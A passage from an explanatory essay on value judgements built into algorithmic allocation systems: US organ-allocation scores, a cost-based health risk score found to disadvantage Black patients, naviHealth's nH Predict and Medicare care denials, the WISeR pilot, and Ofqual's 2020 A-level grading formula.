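The kidney committee set a first version of the weights using the exercise and focus groups of patients and of organ procurement organisations, the regional bodies that recover organs and offer them to hospitals. The committee sent this version for simulation in spring 2022 (Temple, 2025, *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*).

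After seeing the results, the committee changed its approach. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it listed the outcomes it wanted, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and smaller differences between races, and searched for weights that would produce them. In an early round of simulations, patients whose immune systems react to almost every donor lost access to kidneys, so the committee redesigned how the score treats them.

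The table shows the order from the 2022 exercise alongside the weights in four later versions of the score. These weights came from the committee's goals and the MIT optimisation, not from the public's answers.

| Consideration | Place in the 2022 exercise | Share of points in the later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 1 | 9.6% |
| Biologically hard to match | 2 | 49.3% |
| Under 18 | 3–4 | 10.0% |
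| Previous living donor | 3–4 | 9.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 5 | 5.9–7.4% |
| Waiting time | 6 | 3.9–5.1% |
| Kidney needed after another organ | 7 | 3.2% |
| Nearness to the donor | 8 | 5.9–7.9% |

The shares are maximums, and few patients get all the points for being hard to match, so 49.3 per cent overstates how often biology would decide. But nearness has risen from last place to above waiting time, and that can reverse the public's preference. In the version with the most weight on nearness, a new patient within 50 nautical miles of the donor gets all 7.9 points for distance and none for waiting. An otherwise identical patient who has waited ten years but is 500 nautical miles away gets 3.9 points for waiting and a quarter of the distance points, about 2.0. That patient's total is 5.9, so they rank lower than the new patient. The same happens in three of the four versions, although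 participants in the exercise had preferred someone who had waited 10 to 15 years to someone nearby.

The committee had a reasonable argument for looking at outcomes. A weight's effect depends on how many patients have the characteristic and how they differ in other ways, which nobody can see from a pair of profiles. A small weight on nearness might keep hundreds of kidneys off long flights, or hardly any. People may be better at judging results than weights, and some of the studies that Keswani and colleagues review ask respondents to compare whole policies by their effects. The committee's goals were also value judgements, and it could have asked the public about them in a second exercise.

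### Why the kidney score stalled

In September 2023, the network's board told the committee to also address donated kidneys that nobody used and kidneys allocated out of sequence. Out-of-sequence allocation happens when an organ procurement organisation skips patients on the ranked list and gives the kidney to someone further down, often because it fears the kidney will spoil while hospitals decide.

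Skipping had become common. Yu (2026) reports in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* that organisations allocated 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. They had once abandoned the order at a median of 393rd place on the list, after hundreds of refusals. Now they did so at a median of 28th place, near the top, where the ranking matters most to patients.

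The committee had hoped to finish its proposal by the end of 2025. That year, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, ordered the network to pause related work on composite scores until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation, according to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026). The kidney score still appears to be on hold. The network has instead been working on a separate, faster route for hard-to-place kidneys, and OPTN (2026) reported in April that parts of the wider effort were still in development or paused.

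### The lung score in use

Lung allocation began using a composite score in 2023. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after the transplant each carried 25 per cent of the points. Being under 18 carried 20 per cent, biological difficulty in finding a match 15, nearness and ease of transport 10, and having been a living donor 5. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) found early evidence of more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

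In October 2025, HRSA linked the score to a rise in out-of-sequence allocation of lungs. The score had widened the sharing of lungs, which put more distant hospitals near the top of each list. At a November meeting of the network's lung committee, one member calculated that following the list through 20 patients could take 11 hours, because hospitals have an hour to answer the first notification and then 30 minutes for each patient (OPTN, 2025).

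HRSA wanted a patient's distance from the donor to count for more. The committee reviewed simulations of three ways to do this. In the simulations, the typical distance organs travelled fell by about 100 nautical miles, but the results also suggested slightly fewer transplants for children and possibly for the shortest patients, who already get fewer transplants and are disproportionately women. In the mildest versions, deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, within the margin of error.

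Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and monitor the figures for longer because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling. When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked raising nearness to 15 per cent of the score and three abstained. Three days later, the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2 (OPTN, 2025).

To make room, the network cut every other share in proportion, multiplying it by 85/90. The share for survival on the waiting list fell from 25 to 23.6 per cent and the share for children from 20 to 18.9, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. The most points a patient could get for the risk of dying on the list fell from 2.5 times the most for nearness to about 1.6 times.

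HRSA's representatives argued that skipping patients is itself unfair and arbitrary. By their figures, skipping had affected one organ in five in the previous year and about 90 per cent of everyone waiting, across all organs. They also said compliance had fallen most in regions where the new scores had changed allocation most. If organisations ignore the list, its carefully chosen weights do little to help the patients they were meant to protect.

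Patients' groups and many lung specialists objected to both the change and the way the board made it. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked in February why the board had overridden its own experts, and argued that the problem had "largely resolved itself". The new weights took effect in May, and public comment ran only afterwards, from 20 May to 3 July. The change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts something permanent.

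The critics have the stronger argument about timing. Out-of-sequence allocation had fallen close to its earlier level by November 2025, and in April 2026 the network credited closer oversight with changing behaviour. The new weights weren't yet in force, so they can't have caused that fall, although the prospect of them may have contributed. In June 2026 HRSA was still building the public dashboard that would show the trend for each organ (OPTN, 2026). Until it exists, outsiders can't easily check whether the extra weight on nearness is helping.

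### Whose answers, and which ones?

A network could fix the most obvious weakness of the 2022 exercise by recruiting a representative panel of patients, or of the public, instead of relying on whoever visits its website. It would still have to choose between patients and the public. Research that Keswani and colleagues cite found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different allocation policies. Patients have the most at stake, but the public supplies the organs and might reasonably expect a say.

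Prejudice is harder to remove, because people don't always recognise it in their own answers. Almost all of the 20 interviewees said unprompted that characteristics such as race, gender and religion should not count. Several, however, wanted to count serious crimes, and some counted obesity against patients they thought were responsible for it. Others objected that obesity can reflect poverty or genes, and that using criminal records could add to existing biases. A model fitted to the answers of people who would count crimes or obesity could disadvantage poor or Black patients without using race or income.

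Some participants in the network's exercise made similar moral judgements in their comments. One wanted to know whether a patient's own behaviour had contributed to the emergency. Another would have given less priority to people who had become hard to match because they hadn't followed earlier treatment.

Designers can leave such facts out of the questions, as the network did with crime and obesity, or first ask people which facts are acceptable, as Freedman and colleagues did. Either way, somebody must decide which preferences a public system may act on, so asking people about their values doesn't entirely replace the designers' own judgement. But it does let others hold designers accountable to people's answers, if the designers publish both those answers and their own reasons for departing from them.

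People may also choose in ways they would not defend. Some interviewees worried that they favoured parents because they were parents themselves, and hoped that an AI system would be more objective. But a model trained on their choices would copy the tendency they wanted it to correct. Another problem is that a model would record a reluctant choice the same way as a confident one. One interviewee decided a hard case but said they "wouldn't sleep well" afterwards. Thirteen of the 20 interviewees thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

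A second round of questions would help with this. After fitting the weights, researchers could show respondents what the weights imply, such as that a new patient nearby would be ranked above someone who has waited ten years, and ask whether they accept it. Some would change their weights and others might defend them. Their revised answers would be a better basis for a public rule than their first choices, because respondents would have seen what they were agreeing to.

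## Predictions that decide who gets care and for how long

A kidney score openly ranks patients by somebody's priorities, but two other American systems looked like neutral forecasts. One predicted the cost of a patient's care, and health systems used it to choose who got extra help. The other predicted how long an older patient would stay in a nursing home, and an insurer's staff reportedly used it to decide when to stop paying. Neither forecast measured what a patient needed, and treating it as if it did was a value judgement, even if nobody involved saw it as one.

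### Cost as a stand-in for sickness

Many American health systems offer extra help, such as a nurse who coordinates treatment, to patients with complex illnesses. They use commercial software to score patients and identify those at highest risk. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

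The software used predicted spending on each patient as a proxy for illness. But spending also depends on whether people can get an appointment, what their insurance covers and whether their doctor refers them to a specialist. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. A model that predicts cost perfectly will give the first patient a higher score, and the second would have to be much sicker to get the same score. Black patients had less access to care, so their scores more often understated how sick they were. This could happen even if the model had no information about race.

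Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is easy to measure and reliably reflects how much care people use. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study's researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

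A health system that aims to save money could defend predicting cost, since it might save most on the patients who are about to become expensive. But it would then be giving out help according to expected savings, and it should tell that to the doctors and patients who think the score measures sickness.

### A discharge date from six million records

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. About half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, a set of private plans that the government pays a fixed amount per member. These plans must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, but they have a financial reason to keep expensive care short.

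NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages rehabilitation after hospital stays for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers. Its software, nH Predict, forecasts how long a patient will need rehabilitation. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews to work out how it operates. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other illnesses, and answers questions such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon. The software searches a database of six million patients for similar people and produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date. News reports call it AI, although the process described here would fit conventional statistics just as well.

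Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was predicted to need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes recorded severe pain and she couldn't dress herself or get to the toilet without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

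NaviHealth has not published any test of the software's accuracy, and it declined to say exactly where the records came from. Even an accurate forecast would have the same weakness as the cost score, because a model trained on patients' records might predict when they leave a nursing home without showing when they are well enough to go. Obermeyer told STAT that length of stay is "not some biological variable", because some patients leave when their money runs out and others because they have family at home.

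The forecast also reflects an average. Suppose ten similar patients needed 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 20, 28 and 35 days of care. The average is 17. If an insurer stops paying for everyone on day 17, seven have had all the care they need, but the three who recover most slowly lose between 3 and 18 days.

### How the forecast reportedly became a target

Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that in 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 3 per cent of the predicted length. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1 per cent. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her partly for missing it and partly for late paperwork.

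The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101 days between them. One patient's quick recovery could offset another's slow one, but the margin was only 1 per cent. One case manager had 27 patients. If their stays varied as much as those of the ten invented patients, chance would typically make their average differ from a perfectly accurate forecast by about 9 per cent. Even with such a forecast, a case manager who let everybody stay for exactly as long as they needed would exceed the target nearly half the time.

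A training document also included a reply for staff to give a nurse who thought a patient was unsafe to leave. They were to explain that the forecast was based on similar patients around the country, and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This reverses the burden of proof, since the nurse is the one who has examined the patient.

UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told STAT that naviHealth does not use a tool to deny care or reward staff for denying it, and that medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth said that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures and that staff did not apply it to individual patients. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, described the tool as a guide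 to the care a patient may need.

Former employees confirmed that a physician had the final say on each denial. But they said that case managers ran the software, assembled the records and timed their reviews to fit the date it predicted, and that physicians usually refused requests for more days. If they are right, the forecast could influence decisions that physicians formally made. Several former employees thought the software itself was useful and blamed the way managers applied it.

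There is also a sound argument for shorter stays. Nursing homes have long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they run less risk of infection. Somebody has to question a long stay, and comparing the patient with similar ones is a reasonable way to start.

### What official investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examines prior authorisation, in which an insurer must approve care before the patient receives it. The report draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3 per cent in 2021 and 22.7 per cent in 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities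 was nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019.

The rise coincided with several efforts to automate reviews. Refusals went up in an early test of one model. According to the minutes of a company committee, this was because the model found evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A 2022 presentation showed a naviHealth coordinator using nH Predict to help decide where a hospital patient should go next. But the investigators did not establish that nH Predict caused the increase, and they called the figures troubling whether technology or human discretion was responsible. The rates count patients whom the insurer refused at the outset, whereas most of STAT's reporting is about patients whose payments stopped partway through a stay.

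More recent figures come from a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. NaviHealth handled half of the requests for admission to nursing facilities that 19 insurers received in June 2024. It refused 14 per cent, compared with 11 per cent when insurers handled requests themselves and 9 per cent at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth also refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation.

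Across all 19 insurers, patients or their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of nursing-facility refusals and won 95 per cent of the time. Out of every 1,000 refusals, 180 were appealed, 171 were reversed and 820 were never appealed. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of mistakes among those 820 may be lower. Still, the insurers reversed at least one in six of their own refusals. The inspector general's findings are about naviHealth's decisions and do not mention nH Predict.

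### What the families allege

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action on behalf of members of UnitedHealth's plans, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

The families allege that the company used nH Predict in place of the claims review it had promised. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) also argues that members overpaid for their insurance as a result. News reports often repeat the suit's claim that the software has a 90 per cent error rate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* traces that number to the share of appealed denials that were reversed.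 According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. Among 10,000 patients with denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, far too few to establish an error rate for the other 9,980.

In February 2025 the judge ruled that federal law pre-empted most of the families' claims. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that two survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law makes part of every contract. Both depend on what the insurance documents promised. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the court let the families seek internal evidence because plan materials said clinicians would make the decisions. A jury could therefore find that UnitedHealth broke this promise without deciding whether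 the forecasts were accurate, or whether a patient should go home when the average patient does.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over most of what the families wanted. According to STAT (2026), the order covers the names of the members of the company's internal AI review board and records of how naviHealth trained and assessed staff on nH Predict. Those records could help settle whether the length-of-stay target worked as the former employees describe.

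In autumn 2026 the case was still at the evidence and expert-report stage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), dated 1 September, gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts. It also let UnitedHealth add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages over prices that a regulator has approved. The court had not yet ruled on whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

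### Appealing against a date

To appeal effectively, a patient has to know what to dispute. If an insurer writes that she can now walk to the bathroom safely, her therapist can send notes showing that she fell on Tuesday, but if it tells her only the date her care ends, she has no claim to contradict. To challenge the software's forecast behind the decision, she would need to know that it exists, which patients the software compared her with, and how she differs from them.

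The people Ross and Herman interviewed said patients seldom had that information. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients for free, said she often found the software's report only after filing a legal complaint. A hospital employee in Massachusetts who asked for explanations was told that they were "proprietary". NaviHealth says it routinely shares the findings with doctors and patients, if not the report itself.

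In their letters, insurers often tell patients only that they no longer meet Medicare's criteria or could manage with a "lower level of care". This is a very thin justification for stopping payment, and if the former employees are right, it is not a faithful explanation. A faithful explanation might be that the software had predicted 17 days and the case manager had a target to meet. The patient could then point out that neither fact is a medical reason to send her home.

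The high success rate of appeals shows that a doctor's evidence can often defeat a refusal. It doesn't show that patients manage well enough without an explanation, because most never appeal, and those who do may have to keep paying while they wait. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost at the first two of Medicare's five levels of appeal before a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay for her whole stay. By then she had gone home with a bill of almost $40,000.

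Winning an appeal may also bring only a few more days of care. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could begin again. NaviHealth says there can be good reasons for repeated denials, such as the installation of a wheelchair ramp since the last one. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, and lost a third appeal days later. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with bacterial meningitis. Nobody has established that leaving the nursing home caused his illness, but the family had to argue for his care three times without learning how naviHealth had chosen the dates for ending it.

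### Medicare's rule on individual circumstances

Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on each patient's circumstances, and may not rely on software that ignores those circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will stay. But the prediction alone cannot justify ending care, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

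Before this software existed, a judge held in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987) that nursing-home patients were entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy, and that blanket rules could not replace it. Medicare also covers skilled care that keeps a patient from getting worse, even if the patient is no longer improving. A forecast based on when similar patients went home can't show whether a particular patient still needs such care.

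The rule's weak point is the word "alone". An insurer can comply on paper by having a physician sign each denial, even if the forecast determined when the review took place and the physician barely read the notes. The Senate investigators saw this risk and recommended stronger rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing reviewers. Six months after the rule took effect, insurers were still issuing large numbers of refusals that they later reversed, according to the inspector general's figures.

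### WISeR brings AI review to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, a six-year pilot that requires it for a short list of services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six companies, one in each state, use AI to check requests against Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a licensed clinician must make any recommendation not to pay.

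CMS had reason to look closely at some of these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an analysis of skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Medicare's average spending on them rose from about $2,300 per service in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Other services on the list, such as steroid injections for back pain, are cheaper but very common.

The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. They receive a percentage of what Medicare would have spent on the treatments they deny, according to The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*. If the share were 10 per cent, a company would earn $500 for refusing a $5,000 procedure and nothing for approving it. CMS monitors the pilot for inappropriate denials, but its payment method gives the companies a financial reason to deny treatment.

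Cohere Health, the company in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care. This is safer than automating denials, because the software's own mistakes lead to too much care instead of too little. Someone must still set the threshold for approval. The Senate investigators found that CVS tested a model built to "Maximize Approvals", and that the insurer concluded the model threatened profits by approving too many cases. Clinicians who receive only the requests the software didn't approve may also be suspicious of them from the start.

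Patients and doctors have reported delays and errors. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who spent ten hours on the road over two trips to get one back injection. Fu's *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards. The pilot refused one part of his planned treatment, which he said blocked the whole procedure. In Texas, officials estimated that reviewers approved only 62 per cent of requests at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

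CMS says the pilot aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, but its own records show early trouble. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and received about 1,800 pages. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months CMS had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems.

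The first measured results appeared in October 2026. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared changes in visits in the six states with those in the rest of the country, using records from two years before the launch to six months after it. Visits for steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other listed services by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Services that needed no approval showed no significant change, which strengthens the case that the pilot caused the fall.

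The study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of requiring approval, because both arrived together. Some of the missing treatments may have been refused, while others may have been delayed or never requested by doctors. Neprash said it was not yet clear whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without treatment and see how many were still in pain, had surgery instead or recovered anyway.

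## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In August 2020, about 275,000 students in England received A-level grades without sitting the exams. A-levels are the main exams for university entry, usually taken at 18 and graded from A* down to E, with U for "ungraded". The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, England's qualifications regulator, designed a formula to calculate the grades instead. A pupil's grade usually depended heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done, much as nH Predict's discharge dates depended on how long similar patients had stayed. The formula used conventional statistics, not machine learning. Ofqual abandoned it four days after the results came out.

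### What the teachers supplied

Ofqual's 319-page technical report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. For each subject, teachers gave every pupil the grade they thought that pupil would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the pupils within each grade, which produced a single list from strongest to weakest.

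Ofqual trusted teachers' rankings of pupils more than the grades they submitted. Earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' predictions were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low, but that teachers were good at ranking pupils. Some schools were also likely to be more generous than others, and Ofqual had no time to train teachers to a common standard. For larger classes, it therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

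Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grades or the order to pupils or parents, so that nobody could put pressure on teachers.

### From a school's past results to this year's grades

For each school and subject, the exam boards worked out what share of pupils had reached each grade or higher over the previous three years. They then adjusted those shares in case this year's class was stronger or weaker than earlier ones, judging by GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. For each grade, the formula was

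P = c + r × (q − p)

- c is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade or higher.
- p is the share who would have got it if they had done as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- q is the same national prediction for this year's class.
- r is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the boards could trace, in this year's class or in past years, whichever is lower.
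- P is the share of this year's class that should get that grade or higher.

If the 2020 class had the same GCSE results as earlier classes, q equalled p and the school got the same spread of grades as before. The exam boards then gave out the grades in the order of the teachers' list.

In an invented example, Amina is top of a chemistry class of 20, and her teachers expect her to get an A*. None of the school's 60 chemistry pupils in the past three years got one. This year's class has better GCSE results than earlier classes. The boards can trace GCSE results for 18 of the 20 pupils, so r is 0.9.

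| Grade or higher | Past results (c) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this class (q) | Share to award (P) | Pupils out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 2% | 3% | 0.9% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 9% | 14% | 9.5% | 2 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 35% | 29.0% | 6 |
| C | 50% | 55% | 65% | 59.0% | 12 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 86% | 85.4% | 17 |
| E | 95% | 94% | 96% | 96.8% | 19 |

For an A*, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.9 per cent. In a class of 20 that is 0.18 of a pupil, which rounds to none, so Amina gets an A. For a U, 3.2 per cent of the class is left. That is 0.64 of a pupil, which rounds to one, so the lowest-ranked pupil gets a U even if the teachers expected a D.

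Amina loses her A* because of her school's record. The national prediction for her class was 3 per cent, or 0.6 of a pupil, which would have rounded up to one A*. Her own GCSE results hardly help. In the example in Ofqual's report, 36 per cent of pupils in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A*. If Amina is in that top tenth, she adds only 36/18 = 2 percentage points to her class's prediction.

In the last step, the boards gave every pupil an artificial mark, on a scale with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the grade boundaries so that each subject's national results came close to the prediction. An A* started at 600 before this adjustment. Amina's mark would be about 581, so she could get the A* only if the national boundary fell by about 19 marks. Her mark would be the same however far ahead of the second pupil she was, because it depended on her place in the list.

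The formula also gave schools no credit for improving. Ofqual considered this and found that few schools improve steadily. Only 0.8 per cent had beaten the national change in GCSE results in both 2015 and 2016, so projecting a trend forward would often have been wrong.

### The exception for small classes

The results of a handful of pupils say little about what the next handful will get. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either number is low:

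size = 1 / (0.5 / pupils this year + 0.5 / pupils in past years)

Amina's class of 20, with 60 predecessors, has a size of 1 / (0.5/20 + 0.5/60) = 30. The boards used the formula alone for sizes above 15, the teachers' grades for sizes below 5, and a blend of the two in between. A class of six with 30 predecessors has a size of 10, so the formula and the teachers' grades counted equally. In a class of three with nine predecessors, which has a size of 4.5, Amina would have kept her A*.

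Ofqual expected this exception to raise results, because teachers tended to be optimistic. It could have kept national results steady by marking larger classes down further, but it decided this would be unfair to their pupils and accepted some grade inflation.

### Who lost and who gained

The exam boards lowered about 281,000 of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, or 39.1 per cent. Of all the grades submitted, 35.6 per cent fell by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent (roughly 1,400) by three or more. The boards raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged.

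Results also improved much more at some types of school than at others. The table compares the calculated grades with the 2019 exam results.

| Type of school | A or above, 2019 | A or above, 2020 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
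| Sixth-form or further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools, 2.5 points against 2.3, but colleges again gained only 0.3.

The exception for small classes is the most likely explanation, since private schools often teach small groups and colleges rarely do. The pattern across subjects supports this. The share of As and A*s rose by 16.5 points in music, where 69 per cent of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, but by only 0.5 points in psychology, where 8 per cent did. Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for the exception, but it let more private school pupils keep their teachers' optimistic grades.

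### National standards before individual accuracy

On 31 March 2020, the education secretary directed Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. Ofqual recognised that giving many pupils too low a grade would have serious consequences, and that this might justify more generous results. It still decided to hold national standards broadly steady, but gave pupils the benefit of the doubt on smaller points. For example, it assumed in its calculations that every pupil would have taken every exam.

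Ofqual made a value judgement when it put the consistency of grades between schools and between years above the accuracy of any one pupil's grade. Its first official aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved, but a formula whose only information about each pupil was a rank could not do that reliably for a pupil unlike earlier pupils at her school. Schools Week (2021) published emails that include a warning, written before the results, that the system would judge pupils "on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit".

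Ofqual had a serious defence of its process. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of A-levels at A or above from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent in one year, compared with a change of about one percentage point the year before. That would have been unfair to students who sat exams in 2019 and would compete with the class of 2020 for jobs and university places. Within the class of 2020, it would have favoured pupils with generous teachers over those with strict ones. Ofqual also checked whether gaps between groups, such as richer and poorer pupils, had widened compared with earlier years, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

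That last finding comes from a test that looked only for new gaps between schools. A method that reproduces each school's past results will also reproduce the existing gaps, which such a test would not detect.

In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, the formula predicted the exact grade for 68 per cent of pupils in history, 61 per cent in maths, 50 per cent in French and 27 per cent in Italian. Ofqual pointed out that examiners marking the same script also disagree about the grade at broadly comparable rates. But the test assumed that teachers had ranked their pupils perfectly. The formula's errors would also tend to hurt strong pupils at schools with weak records and help weak pupils at schools with strong ones, whereas an examiner's error can go either way.

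Ofqual also stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That figure includes the quarter of a million grades that the boards had lowered by one, and a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade.

### Four days later

Results came out on 13 August. Pupils and parents protested, and the decision to award the teachers' grades instead was made on 17 August, according to a notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020). Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that pupils kept the calculated grade if it was higher. The same rule applied to GCSEs, whose results were due on 20 August.

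| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| Calculated grades, 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| Teachers' grades, 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |

Because pupils kept the better of the two grades, the final results were at least as high as those in the bottom row, which means roughly 90,000 more grades at A or above than at the 2019 rate. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. Some pupils have a bad day every year, so predictions made this way could be too high overall without any dishonesty by teachers.

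The return to teachers' grades helped Amina but not pupils whose teachers had graded strictly. Schools' past results also still had some influence, because some schools had adjusted their teachers' grades to match those results before submitting them, or had asked departments to reconsider grades that looked too high. A pupil at one of these schools might have lost an A* this way before the formula was applied, and the reversal could not restore it.

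### A published method and no reason for the pupil

Ofqual published its technical report on the day of the results, including the formula, a worked example and hundreds of tables. Few of the systems in earlier sections have been publicly documented this fully. The model was interpretable in the sense that anyone with the inputs could follow the calculation.

If Amina had asked why she got an A, a faithful explanation would have been that her teachers had ranked her first of 20, that nobody at her school had recently got an A* in chemistry, and that her class's GCSE results were only slightly better than those of earlier classes. Almost all of this is about other people, apart from her rank, which Ofqual had told her school not to discuss with her. No examiner had looked at her chemistry work, so nobody could tell her what it lacked. The British liver score is harder to follow, but it uses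 the patient's own blood tests and illness.

Ofqual could justify using such a method by arguing that grades should mean the same thing at every school. That argument does not show that Amina's work deserved an A rather than an A*. Ofqual more or less conceded this in its report when it wrote, of pupils who believed they would have done better in an exam, "We will never know." Its remedy was an exam in the autumn, which for many would come too late for a university place that year. In a normal year, Amina could have asked for a review of her marked paper.

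After a public consultation, Ofqual had made clear that being easy to explain mattered less than its other aims for the method. But a simpler formula would still have relied on other pupils' results, so it would not have solved Amina's problem. To give her a reason based on her own work, Ofqual would have needed evidence from it, such as a mock exam or coursework marked to a common standard.

The teachers' grades had the opposite weakness. A teacher could point to Amina's mock exam, the kind of evidence that teachers in Ofqual's survey rated strongest, but could not show that a teacher at another school would have given the same grade for it.

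### What Ofqual now allows AI to do in marking

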